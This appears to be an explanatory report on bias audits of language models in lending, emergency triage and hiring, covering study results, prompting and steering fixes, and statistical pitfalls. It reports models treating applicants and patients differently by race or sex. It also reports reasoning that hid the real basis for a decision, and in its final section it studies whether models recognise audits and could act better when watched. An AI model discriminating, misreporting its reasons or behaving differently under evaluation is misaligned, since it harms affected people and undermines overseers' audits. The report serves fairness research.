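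A more legalistic instruction to comply with fair-lending law worked less well. It reduced the approval gap by about 70% and the interest gap by about 30%, but partly by making white applicants worse off. Their approval rate fell by about 4 percentage points, while Black applicants' rose by only 2. Interest rates rose for both groups, by about 18 basis points for white applicants and 8 for Black applicants. A bank that looked only at the interest gap would see an improvement even though its Black customers were paying more than before.

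Agarwal and colleagues tried three separate instructions, telling the model to obey the credit discrimination law, to ignore the neighbourhood's demographics, or to act as a fair-lending examiner. The table gives the average gap in refusals, in percentage points.

| Instruction | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 8.8 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
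| Obey the law | 10.3 | 9.2 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Ignore the neighbourhood | 5.6 | 8.2 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| Act as an examiner | 14.1 | 9.7 | 1.8 | 3.8 |

The gap grew in seven of the twelve cases. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighbourhood halved its gap, but no instruction reduced the gap for all four models.

The instructions also changed the reasons given for refusals. When told to obey the law, Qwen2.5-7B gave fewer reasons for the minority-neighbourhood applications than for their copies, but it cited "other" more often. For Black neighbourhoods in Illinois, it cited "other" in 68% of refusals, compared with 42% for the copies. Without the instruction, the figures were 61% and 46%.

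The two studies differ in too many ways to show why the instruction worked in one and not the other. GPT-4 Turbo is probably much better at following instructions than a model small enough to run on a single chip. Bowen and colleagues also put the instruction directly before each question, while Agarwal and colleagues put it at the start of the prompt, where the unfamiliar chat format may have weakened its effect.

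Bowen and colleagues tested their instruction only on applications that stated the applicant's race. It may not work when a name or address suggests the applicant's race, which is the situation a bank would face. A bank that wants to use such an instruction should test it on its own model and prompt, and check each group's approvals, rates and reasons as well as the gaps between groups.

### Race inside the model

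Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, worry that an instruction may hide a bias without removing it. They tested five open-weight models on 197 simulated mortgage applicants. Given a full financial profile, all five charged Black applicants more than identical white ones, by an average of 5 to 32 basis points depending on the model. The difference depended heavily on how much information the prompt contained. Command R charged Black applicants 97 basis points less when the prompt gave only a credit score and race, but 23 more when it gave a full profile.

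The models also responded to the name of the applicant's university. Cook and Kazinnik replaced the applicant's race with Howard University, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young University (BYU), where fewer than 1% of students are Black. When the application included a full profile, Howard graduates paid between 1 and 16 basis points more than BYU graduates. BYU is a poor comparison because nearly all of its students are Mormon, so the experiment also changed the applicant's likely religion.

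To see how race affects the models internally, the researchers used pairs of sentences that differed only in the word "Black" or "white". Each layer of a model turns the sentence it reads into a long list of numbers. The typical difference between the lists for the two sentences gives a pattern that represents race. In Mistral, the name of the university strongly activated this pattern, even though the prompt didn't mention race.

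Cook and Kazinnik reduced the interest gaps by about a third on average by adding or subtracting a little of the same pattern while the model ran. This correction cut Mistral's gap from 14 basis points to 4 when the prompt gave a full profile and the applicant's race. They chose the correction strength that worked best on the same applicants, so it may work less well on new ones. In some cases, the correction closed the gap by changing the white applicants' rates to match the Black applicants' rates, which doesn't help a Black borrower who is paying too much.

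A racial signal inside a model doesn't necessarily affect its decisions. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) found such a signal in three open-weight models that showed no detectable gap in mortgage approvals between Black and white names, a result that a later section examines. They took 32 applications with white names that Gemma-3-12B had approved and added the typical difference between the model's internal representations of the two groups, magnified up to forty times. Nearly all of the approvals became refusals. The model processes ordinary applications without this change, so the result doesn't show that it would treat a Black applicant worse. It does suggest that a later change to the model or the prompt could make the signal affect decisions.

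### Newer models

No published lending audit appears to cover the strongest commercial models of late 2026. The clearest evidence of a racial gap in a large commercial model comes from tests of GPT-4 Turbo and other models of its time. The more recent studies used small or medium-sized open-weight models.

Bowen and colleagues suggest that the gaps may persist in future models, since the more advanced models in their study didn't consistently do better. The hiring experiments give some reason to doubt this, since in the largest one only the oldest model favoured white candidates. Lending results could have changed in the same way, but a bank can't assume so, because a model's bias can differ between tasks. The experiment is easy to repeat, since Bowen and colleagues printed their prompt in full and testing another model takes 6,000 short requests.

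## Patient-description experiments in medicine

Medical experiments use the same basic method as lending ones, but their results are harder to interpret because a patient's sex or age sometimes should change a doctor's decision, whereas a loan applicant's race should never change a bank's.

The tester starts with a vignette, a short description of a case. For example, a 58-year-old arrives at an emergency department with chest pain, a pulse of 104 and a history of high blood pressure. The patient might be a man in one copy and a woman in another. For each copy, a model recommends how soon to see the patient, which tests to run, or how to treat the problem.

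If the AI gives different answers for two copies of a patient description, it may not be obvious which patient is worse off. Almost every loan applicant wants to be approved, but a patient doesn't benefit from an unnecessary scan or operation. The tester therefore needs some idea of what the right care is, in addition to checking whether the answers match.

### One case, thirty-two patients

The largest experiment of this kind appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), a press release from the hospital system where most of the work took place, Omar and colleagues gave nine LLMs 1,000 emergency cases. They described the patient in each case in 32 different ways and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations.

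The models more often recommended CT or MRI scans for high-income patients, and more often recommended no further tests for low-income patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that they also directed patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often. It reports that LGBTQIA+ patients received mental health referrals at six to seven times the rate for other groups. That ratio isn't meaningful without the underlying rates, since it could describe 6% compared with 1% or 60% compared with 10%.

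Some of these differences are easier to defend than others. A homeless patient with pneumonia may need a hospital bed because she has nowhere warm to recover. But a gay man with a sprained ankle doesn't need a psychiatric assessment, and a patient's income doesn't affect what a scan would show. A doctor might reasonably ask whether the patient can afford the scan, but if a model leaves it out without saying so, the patient doesn't get to decide.

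The problem persisted in GPT-5. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, gave the model 500 emergency vignettes with the same number of patient labels, plus a copy with no label. GPT-5's decisions varied with the label at least as much as GPT-4o's, and more on several measures. The unlabelled copy helps to show whether a model is giving one group more care than usual or another group less.

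*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that one, Qwen, suggested that women needed less pain medication.

### Men and women in emergency triage

Triage nurses decide how urgently each patient needs care. American hospitals mostly use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested whether five models assign the same level to men and women.

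Researchers took 9,346 cases from the records of a Boston hospital, including the patient's complaint, vital signs and medications. The records contain no names, so the researchers added first names that matched each patient's sex and race. They then made a copy of each case with the opposite sex and a new name. They used four versions of the instructions and collected 374,275 answers in total.

The table shows the results with ordinary instructions. The third column shows the number of pairs in which the woman got the less urgent level, divided by the number in which the man did. The net gap, calculated from the first two results, is the difference between those two numbers as a share of all pairs. The last column shows the results when the test was repeated with the patient's name, age and sex removed.

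| Model | Pairs given different levels | Woman less urgent ÷ man less urgent | Net gap against women, pp | Pairs given different levels, details removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 4.4 | 11.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 1.7 | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 0.5 | 4.8% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | −0.5 | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | −1.8 | 63.5% |

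DeepSeek and Gemini rated women as less urgent significantly more often than men, while Nemotron showed a slight difference in the opposite direction. The small gaps for GPT-4.1-Nano and Mistral could be due to chance.

Young and Matthews also conclude that all five models are sensitive to gender, because each gave different levels in more than 5% of pairs. The last column casts doubt on this. It shows how often the answers differed once the name, age and sex were removed, which makes the two copies of a case identical, so any difference is noise. For DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron, this happened about as often as differences between the male and female versions, or more often. Most of their gender differences are therefore probably random. DeepSeek's bias against women is still real, because random differences would go against men just as often. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues,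 2026), which includes a triage test, offers a correction for this kind of noise that a later section explains.

The same problem affects the researchers' inference that age accounts for some of the bias. They base it on DeepSeek's ratio, which was 1.25 when they removed only the name and sex and 1.00 when they also removed age. But the first figure compares each original case with a stripped copy, while the second compares two identical stripped copies, which should give a ratio of about 1 whatever the cause of the bias.

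The gap was widest for chest pain. DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent in 91 pairs and the man in 10. For Gemini, the ratio was nearly 5 to 1. This matches a long-standing problem in human care, where women with heart trouble wait longer and get fewer tests. But the models don't simply copy human patterns. Gemini's bias against women was strongest over 65 and absent under 45, while among people admitted to hospital with heart attacks, the gap in deaths between women and men is largest under the age of 50.

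Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, also tested triage, using combinations of sex and race. According to Young and Matthews's summary, the models' preferences appeared in particular clinical situations.

Telling the models to ignore demographics had mixed effects, as it did in lending. Gemini's ratio fell from 1.34 to 1.10 and DeepSeek's barely moved. Mistral and GPT-4.1-Nano gave different levels in more than a third of pairs, roughly three times as many as without the instruction. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made all five models agree less with the nurses. Gemini put 93% of patients in the most urgent category, so extreme a result that I would want to rule out a fault in how the software read its answers.

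Removing the patient's details prevents a model from responding to them, but it also removes age, which matters in triage. DeepSeek matched the nurse's triage level in 36% of cases with the details and 32% without them. Gemini's match rate fell by only about one percentage point.

A paired test can also miss the most dangerous errors. Gemini assigned level 2 to 78% of the patients whom nurses had put in level 1. If a model makes that mistake for both the man and the woman in a pair, the pair counts as fair.

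These vignettes also don't reproduce real triage, because a nurse can see that a patient is struggling to breathe, whereas the models had only text. The nurses' decisions may themselves be biased, so they are an imperfect standard.

*Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) uses the method to examine nurses' decisions. The researchers trained a model to imitate recorded triage decisions at a hospital in Bordeaux, France, then swapped the patients' sex. If the model has learned the nurses' habits, its decisions on the altered copies should reveal them. Young and Matthews cite an analysis of more than 150,000 admissions to the hospital, which found that identical cases got a less urgent score about 2.1% more often when the patient was described as a woman. The French team reproduced the pattern on American data, but warns that clinicians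 would need to reassess cases blind before it could draw conclusions about bedside care.

### Typing errors, slang and hesitation

Many patients now describe their symptoms in writing, and the way they write can change a model's advice. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, altered about 200 cancer patients' messages and Reddit health posts in nine ways meant to leave the medical facts unchanged. They then asked GPT-4 and three other models whether the patient should manage at home, visit a clinician, or get a resource such as a lab test.

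The models' answers varied even when the message stayed the same, so the researchers reran the original messages and measured how much more the advice changed after each alteration. The table shows six of the nine results for the question about managing at home, in percentage points above the change seen in the reruns.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed to "manage at home" | Wrongly changed to "manage at home" |
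|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic or slangy language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Hesitant language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Patient's gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* says that all nine changes increased suggestions to manage at home by 7 to 9 percent, but that figure counts changes of advice in either direction. Switches towards staying at home rose by about 5 points on average, and for typing errors the rise was too small to distinguish from chance. Overall accuracy on these messages changed little, even though the models wrongly advised more people to stay at home.

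Women generally fared worse than men. Most of the alterations made the models change their advice about visiting a clinician more often for women, and the models more often wrongly stopped recommending a visit to women. Advice about staying at home was often less stable for men, but the models were more likely to wrongly tell women to stay at home. Gourabathina and colleagues also removed the gender from each message and had the models guess it. Patients whom the models took for women had similar disadvantages, so deleting the word "female" may not protect a woman whose writing suggests her sex.

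The evidence about other patients is less direct because the researchers didn't collect messages from them. Instead, they used extra spaces and typing errors to represent people with limited English or little experience with technology, and hesitant language to represent people with health anxiety. A small language model, Llama-3-8B, wrote the hesitant and dramatic versions and classified all the models' answers. Clinicians' judgments were available for only 60% of the Reddit posts and 80% of the cancer cases.

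In a separate test, the researchers simulated conversations between patients and models, using more than 1,300 exam-style cases. The models' diagnoses became about 7 points less accurate after each kind of change. It is odd that accuracy fell by nearly the same amount for capital letters, stray spaces and a change of gender, and something else the altered versions had in common may have contributed.

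The researchers told MIT News that in follow-up work the same kinds of changes did not affect the accuracy of human clinicians, who seem to cope better than the models. The four models tested are now old, so a clinic would have to repeat the test on its own system.

It is also debatable whether wording is ever completely irrelevant. A patient who normally writes clearly but sends a garbled message might be having a stroke. A test of typing errors should therefore use cases in which clinicians agree that the errors have no medical significance.

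### When the answers should differ

Suppose a 28-year-old has sudden pain in the lower abdomen. If the patient is a woman who could be pregnant, the doctor should order a pregnancy test, because a pregnancy outside the womb can kill her. A man with the same symptoms doesn't need one. An experiment that required identical answers for both patients would therefore penalise a model for good care.

Suppose two patients have the same broken leg, and a model recommends a weaker painkiller for the Black patient than for the white one. This difference would be unwarranted. Young and Matthews cite a study that found a similar bias in people. White medical students and trainee doctors who held false beliefs about Black people's biology rated Black patients' pain lower and chose less accurate treatment. *Same child, different risk* describes research by Omiye and colleagues in which four commercial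 models also repeated debunked claims about race and medicine.

Young and Matthews left out pregnancy and conditions such as prostate and ovarian problems, where differences in a model's answers are most clearly warranted. This makes the remaining comparisons easier to interpret, but the test can't show whether a model handles the excluded cases properly.

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have wrongly treated fairness as ignoring group membership. They found that 32 of 37 earlier fairness benchmarks rewarded models for treating all groups alike. They call the ability to recognise legitimate differences "difference awareness", and wrote 16,000 questions to test it. Half of the questions require distinguishing between groups. For example, a shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a job applicant's hijab but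 not for a baseball cap.

Their benchmark doesn't include medical reasons for treating groups differently, but its two measures would work for vignettes. Suppose clinicians write 200 pairs of cases. They decide in advance that the correct care differs in 100 pairs and is the same in the other 100. A model answers as follows:

| | Correct difference | Wrong difference | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
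| 100 pairs that should differ | 60 | 5 | 35 |
| 100 pairs that should match | – | 20 | 80 |

- Difference awareness = correct differences ÷ pairs that should differ = 60 ÷ 100 = 60%
- Contextual awareness = correct differences ÷ (correct differences + differences in pairs that should match) = 60 ÷ (60 + 20) = 75%

An ordinary swap test would count all 85 differing pairs as possible bias. A model that ignored the patient's sex would score perfectly on that test while giving at least one patient the wrong care in 100 of the 200 pairs. With the two measures, the tester can see the 35 missed differences and the 20 unwarranted ones.

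Wang and colleagues found that Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o rarely scored above 75% on either measure, although both had nearly perfect scores on two popular fairness tests. Telling models to be unbiased usually reduced their difference awareness. Some models that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation changed their answer when told to be fair. A hospital that adds such an instruction to prevent discrimination could therefore keep some patients from getting correct care.

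Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, think that models can often recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is easier. They had ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, decide whether a situation called for different treatment before answering the question. This method scored highest on difference awareness in 28 of 40 comparisons with other prompting methods. But a model can raise that score by differentiating too readily, and the questions were not medical. A hospital would therefore need to test models on its own cases for both missed and unwarranted differences in treatment.

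The main objection to difference awareness is that somebody has to decide which differences are legitimate, and doctors have been wrong about this before. For years, a standard formula for kidney function adjusted the result for Black patients. American kidney specialists recommended dropping the adjustment in 2021, but a test written in 2019 might have treated using it as correct care.

Testers can reduce this risk by stating the underlying medical fact in the vignette where possible. The abdominal pain vignette could say whether the patient might be pregnant, and a vignette about an inherited disease could give a genetic test result instead of the patient's ancestry. The tester could then expect the same answer for any two patients with the same medical facts. This won't always work, because in an emergency the patient's age and sex may be all that the doctor knows.

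Chest pain is a harder case, but I think clinicians should treat DeepSeek's lower urgency ratings for women as unwarranted unless evidence on chest pain specifically shows that the women can safely wait longer. Heart attacks are more common in men than in women of the same age, which could justify the difference. Men and women to whom DeepSeek gave the same urgency level were also admitted to hospital at almost the same rate. But that comparison covered all complaints together, and doctors' decisions to admit patients may themselves be biased. Triage is also meant to avoid missing serious illness.

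### Physician-written rubrics

A vignette experiment usually records an answer only as a level or as yes or no, but a rubric can be used to assess the whole reply. For a message about chest pain, a doctor might award five points for telling the patient to call an ambulance and two for asking about other symptoms, and deduct four for suggesting antacids and rest. The score is the points earned divided by the points available, so a reply that only tells the patient to call an ambulance gets 5 ÷ 7, or 71%.

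OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, uses this approach, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

The newer version, *HealthBench Professional*, tests the work that clinicians bring to ChatGPT, divided into advice on patient care, writing and documentation, and medical research. At least three physicians wrote and revised each rubric. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives these scores from April 2026:

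| Source of the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians with unlimited time and web access | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 60.5 on a length-adjusted version of the score, according to LLM Reference's *HealthBench Professional*. OpenAI chose tasks that its own models found difficult, so a score of 60 doesn't mean that 40% of a model's everyday advice is wrong. That choice could also distort comparisons with other companies' models.

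These scores provide little evidence about discrimination. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* lists the qualities its health tests assess, including accuracy, safety, communication and appropriate referrals for care. The list doesn't include equal quality for different groups of patients, and the published scores aren't broken down by patients' sex or race.

High-quality answers don't guarantee fairness either. GPT-4.1 outscored physicians on the original HealthBench. But Mekky and colleagues added patients' gender and ethnicity to clinical exam questions and measured how much each model's accuracy changed. GPT-4.1 scored only 0.36 out of 1 for fairness, compared with 0.81 for Claude 4 and 0.35 for a small Llama model.

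Testers could combine the two methods by giving a model several copies of each HealthBench conversation, each describing a different patient, and comparing the rubric scores. Physicians would have to adjust some rubrics, for example by awarding points for a pregnancy test only when the patient could be pregnant. The rubrics would then reward warranted differences in the answers, so a remaining gap in scores between groups would be much easier to interpret than a change of answer alone.

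## How the design of an audit affects its result

Some studies that swap the names on applications have found that language models penalise minority applicants, while others have found that models favour them or treat everyone alike. Of the eight earlier audits listed in *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026), two found that models favoured women and ethnic minorities, four found the opposite, and two had mixed results. In one of the mixed studies (Nghiem et al., 2024), two models preferred women when choosing among several candidates but gave them lower salaries when setting pay for one person at a time.

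Audits like these can differ in at least five ways:

- The model. In the largest hiring experiment, only the oldest model favoured white men.
- The signal. An application can state the person's race or suggest it through a name, a dialect or a neighbourhood.
- The question. The model may give a score, answer yes or no, or rank several people.
- The context. Some prompts contain only a résumé, while others describe the employer and how selective it is.
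- The statistics. Researchers have different ways of separating a real gap from chance.

Audits can disagree even when they test the same models. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) compares ten bias tests on the same ten models. Eight of the tests detected gender bias about occupations, but they ranked the models differently from most to least biased. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, their agreement was 0.07, below the average of 0.12 for random rankings. The direction of the bias also varied with the task. Models that had to choose between equally qualified candidates mostly chose women, but their free writing followed traditional stereotypes.

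Each test had only 12 to 40 questions, so noise explains some of the disagreement. But when the researchers added six weaker models, which differed more from one another, the tests still didn't agree. An employer who bought the "fairest" model according to one test might have bought a different model if they had used another test.

### How the audit signals race

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for advice about health, pay and the law. The right advice never depended on the user's race, which the researchers signalled through a first name, an earlier conversation, African American dialect or a direct statement.

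In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two signals produced clear racial gaps in opposite directions. An auditor who used only one signal would have disagreed with most signals about the direction of the gap 32% of the time. Many of the gaps were tiny, especially those from names and earlier conversations, so some of these disagreements have little practical importance.

Names may have a small effect because models don't always infer race from them. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it identified Black users 99% of the time from a direct statement but only 9% to 36% of the time from a first name, depending on the list of names. But Morla and colleagues found that four models identified the intended race for every full name in their audit when asked about the names alone. A model may be able to infer race from a name without using that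 information in an ordinary conversation.

A model can also react to a signal without identifying anyone's race. The wording itself may have affected the advice of OLMo2-7B, a small model. It never guessed that users writing in African American dialect were Black, yet the dialect changed its advice more than it changed the other models' advice.

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) reports that explicit signals tend to produce larger gaps than subtle ones. GPT-4 Turbo's mortgage approvals showed the same pattern, so a bank whose files contain names and addresses should use those as the signals in its tests.

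### Scores, yes-or-no answers and rankings

A yes-or-no question can hide differences that a score would reveal. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé. One model, MiniMax-M3, lowered its average score from 72 to 59.5 out of 100 but still shortlisted the candidate every time. If losing three qualifications doesn't change the answer, a different name probably won't either. An audit that used only this résumé and a yes-or-no question could therefore find no bias even if the model gave one group lower scores.

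The order of the candidates affects rankings and side-by-side comparisons. Roy and colleagues showed four models a stronger and a weaker résumé together, and all four chose the stronger one more often when it came second. Two of them chose it less than half the time when it came first. But in an experiment in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), being listed first helped. An auditor who always listed the Black candidate first could mistake an order effect for a racial preference.

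Lukk argues that the format of the question can explain why audits conflict. He gave fourteen models requests for help with rent, medical bills or education, modelled on GoFundMe fundraising appeals. When the models rated each request individually from 1 to 5, they gave Black claimants 0.09 points more than white claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 and Asian claimants 0.05. When they ranked requests side by side, they placed Asian claimants 0.067 places lower than white claimants, or one place in every fifteen rankings. The rankings showed no clear gap between white claimants and Black or Hispanic claimants.

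The models also divided $10,000 among the claimants. When the requests were identical except for the names, a typical model split the money equally every time. When the claimants' stories also differed, the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. Some of this increase may be noise, because Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of its direction, so chance gaps in opposite directions couldn't cancel out. Both gaps were small compared with the effect of the stories. Claimants who blamed their situation on something like heavy drinking got $795 more if they had taken steps to address it.

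### The test in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran examined whether the reversal between ratings and rankings also occurs in decisions that regulators care about. They invented twelve applications each for hiring, lending and medical triage, and tested every application under 40 different names. The names suggested white, Black, Hispanic or Asian men and women. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated each application from 1 to 5, gave a yes-or-no decision, and ranked applications in sets of four. The study used 40,726 requests, including those for follow-up experiments.

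In the main ranking test, the four applications differed in quality as well as in the applicants' race, so no set looked like an obvious test of discrimination. The researchers rotated the names so that each group appeared equally often with strong and weak applications and in each position on the list.

The reversal didn't appear. For Black applicants in hiring, the difference between the rating gap and the ranking gap was 0.01 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17). The 36 comparisons covered three fields, three question formats and four groups (Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants against white applicants, and women against men). None was significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

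The models still rated Black applicants higher than white applicants, by 0.047 points in hiring and 0.045 points in lending. Either gap would have counted as significant on its own. Both are about half the size of the gap Lukk found, and in the same direction.

Lukk also required the models to give every claimant a different rank, whereas Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties. Without ties, a model with no preference must still rank someone last, so the ban on ties may have contributed to the ranking penalty for Asian claimants.

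### What a null result rules out

A null result may only mean that the audit was too small to detect an effect, which researchers can check in several ways. This caveat also applies to Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage study.

Researchers can check an audit with a planted control, adding a bias of known size to the data to see whether the analysis finds it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with their triage rankings. They estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 at 0.48, one of 0.25 at 0.19, and one of 0.10 at 0.08, though they couldn't distinguish the last from zero. The ranking gap in Lukk's study was smaller still, so these controls don't show that the audit could have detected it.

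A second check is the detection floor, the smallest gap that a study would have an 80% chance of detecting:

detection floor = 2.8 × standard error

The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary by chance if someone repeated the study. The 2.8 is the square root of the 7.85 in the earlier sample-size formulas.

Researchers can also calculate an equivalence bound, the largest gap that is still compatible with the data:

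equivalence bound = size of the estimated gap + 1.645 × standard error

Auditors choose in advance a gap that would matter, called the margin. If the upper bound on the gap is below the margin, they have evidence that any real gap is smaller than the margin. Vohra and Ravikiran set the margin for rankings at 0.067 places, the size of Lukk's gap for Asian claimants.

| Rankings of Black and white applicants | Standard error (places) | Detection floor | Lowest possible equivalence bound |
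|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, original 150 sets | 0.090 | 0.251 | 0.148 |
| Hiring, all 750 sets | 0.027 | 0.074 | 0.044 |
| Lending | 0.047 | 0.132 | 0.077 |
| Triage | 0.083 | 0.232 | 0.137 |

The last column shows what the bound would be if the estimated gap were zero. For lending and triage, even an estimate of zero wouldn't have ruled out a gap of 0.067. The same was true of the original hiring data, so the researchers added 600 sets of applications. The estimated hiring gap was then 0.008 places, which gives a bound of 0.008 + 0.044, or 0.052, and rules out a gap of 0.067.

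The result has two weaknesses. First, the researchers disclose that they decided to collect the extra data after seeing the original estimate. Second, the bound applies only to Black applicants, but Lukk found the ranking penalty for Asian claimants and no clear penalty for Black ones, so a small penalty for Asian job applicants remains possible.

The paper's title, *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, also overstates its evidence. Being listed first improved a ranking by 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect on the rankings was 0.049, but the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

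### Chance differences among six groups

Some audits compare many groups at once and report the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring groups. Morla and colleagues did this in AgentFairBench, which covers hiring, lending and triage. They submitted each application under six different names, suggesting men and women who were white, Black or Hispanic. To estimate the noise, they submitted identical applications twice and measured how much the score changed. In an early draft of the paper, the spread among the six groups was about 2.4 times this change, which they took as evidence of substantial disparity.

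Most of that ratio came from comparing the gap between the highest and lowest of six results with the gap between two. If you roll two ordinary dice, the numbers differ by 1.9 on average. If you roll six, the highest and lowest differ by 4.1 on average. The second gap is about 2.1 times the first, even though the dice are all the same.

For noise that follows a bell curve, the average spread among six results is 2.53 standard deviations and the average difference between two is 1.13, so the ratio is 2.25. The observed 2.4 was therefore only about 7% more than chance would produce. The inflation depends on the number of groups:

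| Groups compared | Spread relative to the difference between two runs, with no bias |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1.82 |
| 6 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 2.73 |

Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. If a model approves each application at random with a 10% chance, two copies of the same application will get different answers 18% of the time. Six copies will get a mix of answers 47% of the time, which is 2.6 times as often.

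The solution is to compare the spread among six groups with the spread among six results that differ only by noise. The triage experiment by Young and Matthews doesn't need this correction, because it already compared two versions of a patient with two identical copies.

Morla and colleagues applied the correction to 7,909 decisions by three Claude models and Llama 3.1 8B. They then used a second test, which shuffles the group labels within each application 10,000 times and checks whether the real group averages differ more than the shuffled ones. This test can detect a small but consistent bias. If a model always lowers one group's scores by two points while noise moves every score by five, the spread barely changes, but the group's average will still be lower across many applications.

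Four of the 34 combinations of model, field and prompt showed a significant difference in the second test, all of them in hiring. White men had the lowest average score in all four, but the gap between the highest and lowest groups was only 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. In a fifth combination, which narrowly missed significance, Black men scored lowest and the gap was 4.5 points. It is therefore uncertain which group tends to score lowest, although white men also scored lowest overall on a second set of résumés.

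Small differences in scores can still affect decisions near a cut-off. In one of the four combinations, Claude Sonnet advanced 65% of Black women and 50% of white men, a ratio of 0.77, which fails the four-fifths rule. This comparison used only 24 invented résumés.

### Adding realistic job details

The prompts in these experiments were less detailed than those an employer might use. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this affects the results. They first gave models real IT résumés under names that suggested different races and sexes, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Each prompt contained one of four warnings against bias, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a detailed explanation of fair hiring. With these simple prompts, the gaps between groups were close to zero.

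The researchers then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, Mistral Small 24B's gap in favour of Black candidates rose from 2 percentage points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across the experiments, every gap favoured Black or female candidates, and the largest average gap was about 12 points.

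The anti-bias instructions therefore did not prevent bias once the prompt became more realistic. All the main results come from prompts with such an instruction, so they don't show whether the instructions reduced the gaps, had no effect, or helped push the models towards Black and female candidates. Deleting the phrases in Meta's description that praised diversity made little difference.

Small changes to the prompt had effects that would have been hard to predict. The racial gap in the three commercial models disappeared when the researchers asked for reasoning before the answer, but returned when they also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. In 63 cases, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the candidate's race or sex was different, and its written reasoning never mentioned either.

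Changing the models internally worked better than giving them instructions. The researchers used a method similar to Cook and Kazinnik's, but set the internal patterns for race and sex to a neutral midpoint. This kept the gaps below 2.5 points in four open-weight models, although one model's score on the MMLU knowledge test fell by 3.7 points.

These experiments usually left out the job description, an important part of real screening. The largest hiring experiment, by Gao and colleagues, used real job ads, but none of its racial gaps exceeded about 3 points. Realistic details therefore don't always produce a large gap, but an employer can't know the effect of its own prompt without testing it. The null result from Vohra and Ravikiran offers little reassurance, because their short applications and minimal instructions resemble the simple setting where Karvonen and Marks also found almost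 no bias.

### Whether models recognise an audit

A model that receives four applications identical except for the names might recognise them as a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. Vohra and Ravikiran investigated this by showing models their earlier requests in a new conversation and asking what each request was for. Some models chose from a list that included "a test of fairness or demographic bias". In a separate experiment, they answered in their own words.

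| Applications in the set | Called a fairness test, multiple choice | Called a fairness test, own words |
|---|---|---|
| Identical, with names from different racial groups | 100% | 89% |
| Identical except for a hobby or neighbourhood, with names from one group | 100% | 89% |
| Different quality, with names from different racial groups | 70% | 2% |
| Different quality, with names from one group | 74% | 5% |

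Models classified the transparent audits as fairness tests in 89% to 100% of cases, but they also gave that label to applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. They seem to have responded to the near-identical applications rather than to the racial comparison in particular. The multiple-choice question also suggested the answer, which probably explains why so many models chose "fairness test" even when the set contained no racial comparison.

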